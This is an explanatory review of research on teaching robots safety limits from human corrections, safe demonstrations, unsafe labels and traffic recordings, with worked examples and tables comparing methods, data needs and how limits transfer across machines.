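Demonstrations of barely safe behaviour can be hard to obtain. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let people correct a robot while it works. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC): it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Its safety limit is a weighted sum of features. The robot uses only the direction of a correction, such as "left" or "slower", not its strength.

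The method assumes that people correct the robot before it breaks their limit. It also assumes that, on average, a correction reduces

task cost − γ·ln(margin)

where the margin is how far the robot is from the limit and γ sets the importance of safety. The second term grows steeply as the margin shrinks, so safety outweighs the task near the limit.

For example, suppose the robot has to learn only its speed limit, each extra metre per second reduces the task cost by 1, and γ is 0.2. Someone slows the robot down when it is driving at 1.9 m/s. The first assumption implies that the limit is above 1.9 m/s. The second implies that it is at most 2.1 m/s, because with a margin above 0.2 m/s, the lost speed would matter more than the added safety.

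With several weights, each correction similarly provides two inequalities, which cut away part of the space of possible weights. The robot next tries the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining space. This choice guarantees that each correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of weights. If the assumptions hold, corrections never remove the weights the person would accept. Those weights occupy a nonzero volume, so learning must end after finitely many corrections.

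In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the starting space was a square with sides of 8 units, and any weights within 0.02 of the true ones were acceptable. The maximum is then

ln(π × 0.02² / 64) / ln(1/2) ≈ 15.6

or 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues give 17.28, apparently because they left out π. Simulated corrections took 11.8 attempts on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used their strength.

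If the starting space contains no acceptable weights, it shrinks to zero volume at its original edge. The robot reports misspecification when its final estimate is very close to that edge. Xie and colleagues tested this with a starting square too small to include the true weights, and the estimate moved to the edge within seven corrections.

They did not test a missing feature, which could be harder to detect. In the speed example, a correction at 1.9 m/s in the hall puts the limit between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, and one at 0.4 m/s in the corridor puts it between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s. No single limit satisfies both, which would show that speed alone is not enough. But if every correction comes from the hall, one limit can fit them all, and the robot has no sign that a feature is missing. The robot arm that confused avoiding a person with avoiding a laptop had the same problem.

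### What 15 people taught two robots

Fifteen people from Arizona State University, 13 of them men, tried the method in two simulation games and on a real robot arm.

| Task | Trials | Successful | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a simulated drone through a gate | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Move a simulated arm through a slot | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pour water with a real arm while it moves | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

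A game trial failed if the person made more than 25 corrections or gave up. On the real arm, the maximum was 15 corrections, and success meant pouring more than 50 g of water into a sink. According to Xie and colleagues, mistaken corrections were the main reason for failure. A mistaken correction can remove the right weights, and later corrections can't restore them.

The features were bumps centred on fixed positions and angles, so a weighted sum of them could represent a curved boundary. People could evidently teach such a boundary with few corrections, but they did not try any other method for comparison. In the games, the limit was also a visible physical opening. The results therefore show that people can convey a limit to a robot, but provide little evidence about the form of their own sense of what is safe. The pouring task was closer to a personal judgment, because participants kept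 correcting the arm until they were satisfied with its motion.

The drone's learned limit matched only the top edge of the gate, because all the targets were above the gate. The drone always approached on its way up, and most corrections concerned the top edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone puts a target below the gate. It had suitable features but lacked data for such targets. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this problem by having the robot request demonstrations between start and goal points chosen to reduce its uncertainty about the limit.

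### Limits learned by neural networks

A neural network can represent a limit of almost any shape, such as |x| ≥ 1, without a designer choosing the right form in advance, but it needs more data and usually has no guarantee like CoCoRL's.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, trained a network on labels of "safe" and "unsafe". An evaluator watches a run and marks a stretch of it as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The network must infer which moments were unsafe. The direct approach multiplies the probabilities that each moment is safe, but this product approaches zero over long stretches. For example, if 100 moments are each 95% likely to be safe, the product is 0.6%.

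The researchers instead gave every moment the label of its stretch. Unsafe moments are always labeled unsafe, but so is a safe moment whenever something else goes wrong in the same stretch. If a kind of safe moment is mislabeled more often than not, the network learns to forbid it. These errors therefore make the robot too cautious, provided the labels on the stretches are correct and cover every kind of situation.

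In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, the robot performed at least about 80% as well as one given the true limit. In the hardest tasks, however, the evaluator had to label every moment separately. A script supplied all the labels, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would be noisier.

A network trained only on safe demonstrations has no examples of what to forbid. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, create such examples without running anything unsafe. They learn a model of how the robot moves, then use it to simulate small changes to each demonstration. If a change would have earned a higher reward than the expert's action, they treat it as a violation, since a perfect expert would otherwise have made it. This reasoning requires a known reward and an optimal expert. If the expert were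 careless, the method would mislabel some safe improvements as violations.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area that the new network learned had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method reached 0.43, even though it also received data that could include violations. Robots that planned with the new network still spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. Some of these violations happened because the controller cut corners in the mazes, since even robots that planned with the true map spent up to 6% of their time in forbidden areas.

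When the researchers knew the formula for a limit except for one number, a single demonstration was often enough to estimate that number. The estimates were close in three of four tasks, but in the fourth, the estimated boundary was −2.05 instead of −3.

The table shows how much data the methods used. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

| Method | Form of the limit | Data | Source of the data |
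|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Weighted sum of features | About 7 to 17 corrections | People |
| CoCoRL | Linear in given features | About 200 demonstrations | Simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues, known formula | One unknown number | 1 demonstration | Simulation |
| Zhang and colleagues, neural network | Flexible | 50,000 steps by an expert | Simulation |
| Chirra and colleagues | Flexible | About 1,950 queries in one comparison | Script |

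### Moving a limit to another machine or task

A limit learned from safe demonstrations may depend on the demonstrator's machine as well as on the danger. For example, a car that approaches a tree at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so no safe demonstration shows it going 10 m/s any closer than that. The learner therefore forbids driving at 10 m/s within 10 m of the tree, although the driver only wants to avoid the tree itself. A car that brakes twice as hard needs only 5 m to stop, but under the learned limit it would still have to start braking at 10 m.

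Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the set of all states from which failure is inevitable for the demonstrator's machine, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. They then trained a learner on about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars, one agile and one clumsy, avoiding a round obstacle. The learned limit was close to the obstacle itself for the agile car, but considerably larger for the clumsy one, similar to the tube they had calculated. They point out that earlier studies commonly used agile machines, which made the difference between the learned limit and the obstacle hard to notice.

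A clumsy machine's limit therefore makes an agile machine too cautious. Qadri and colleagues also expect excess caution when a moderately agile machine's limit is applied to a clumsy one, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. In any state where the clumsy machine can still avoid the tree, a more agile one could avoid it too. The clumsy machine does have to plan far enough ahead to brake in time.

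They suggest building limits on features that don't depend on the machine. In the car example, the distance left after braking would work if each car calculated it from its own braking ability, because "distance left ≥ 0" is the right rule for both. They also suggest learning limits from several machines and forbidding only what all of them avoid.

Chirra and colleagues learned a safety limit with a simple simulated robot and successfully used it to train a four-legged robot by excluding readings from the robot's own body. In one task, the four-legged robot broke the true limit 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained with the true limit, though it also earned a lower reward (2.00 against 2.69). Their labels probably helped too, because an evaluator who marks the moment of failure provides information about the danger that safe demonstrations can't.

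A safety limit learned as a penalty can fail when the task changes. Suppose a robot has learned a 4-point penalty for taking a shortcut through a crowd, and the shortcut earns it 3 points. If the shortcut earns 10 points in a new task, the penalty no longer keeps the robot out, but an explicit limit would. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that changes in the reward or the environment can cancel a learned penalty. An explicit limit transfers more safely but takes more data to learn. When each future step counts 90% as much as the one before, their theoretical bound on the number of samples is about 100 times higher for a limit than for a penalty, other things being equal.

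Some limits also depend on the past. *ILCL* (2025) deals with rules about the order of events, such as washing a tool before using it again. A limit that depends only on the current position and speed can't express such a rule, so the robot needs a feature that records what has already happened.

### Limits from real drivers and operators

Recordings of real traffic support a limit like the one in the speed example. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) applied several methods to recordings from German motorways, and all of them learned a minimum distance between the centres of the cars that increased with speed. The minimum was roughly 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s. Near 40 m/s, it was 125 to 150 m or 160 to 180 m, depending on the method. All of these distances take about 3 to 4.5 seconds to cover at the given speed, so a single limit on time headway would describe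 the results better than a limit on speed or distance alone. However, the recordings show how much room drivers left, which may be more than they considered necessary.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used recordings from the same dataset but tested for two fixed limits, a speed of at most 40 m/s and a distance of at least 20 m. At 40 m/s, 20 m is a gap of only half a second. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes these limits as arbitrary and reports that even a simulated expert trained to obey them could not avoid violating them. Although the traffic is real, a good score on this benchmark shows that a method can recover rules chosen by the benchmark's designers.

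People may also want different limits for different obstacles. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), an operator flew a real drone with a controller that pushed back near obstacles. After watching the recording, the operator asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker push near another and none near a third. The system learned a separate strength for each obstacle and reproduced these preferences. To choose a strength for a new obstacle, it would need features that explain why the operator treated the obstacles differently.

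Preferences usually mix safety with other aims. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), the main methods for learning limits from human feedback require someone to first separate safety from the task, either by supplying the task's reward or collecting separate labels for the task and for safety. Someone who prefers a slower robot may want more safety or a smoother ride, and only safety is a reason for a limit. Comfort ratings don't determine where a limit should be either, because comfort falls gradually as a robot comes closer.

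People who feel unsafe may also say nothing. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared unprompted and system-requested feedback from people working alongside a robot. The unprompted feedback was less frequent but more informative about how safe people felt, and more sensitive to safety violations. Some people had a negative impression of the robot's safety that was hard to detect unless they gave feedback at the right moment. A robot that learns only from corrections would keep its limit unchanged when these people didn't correct it.
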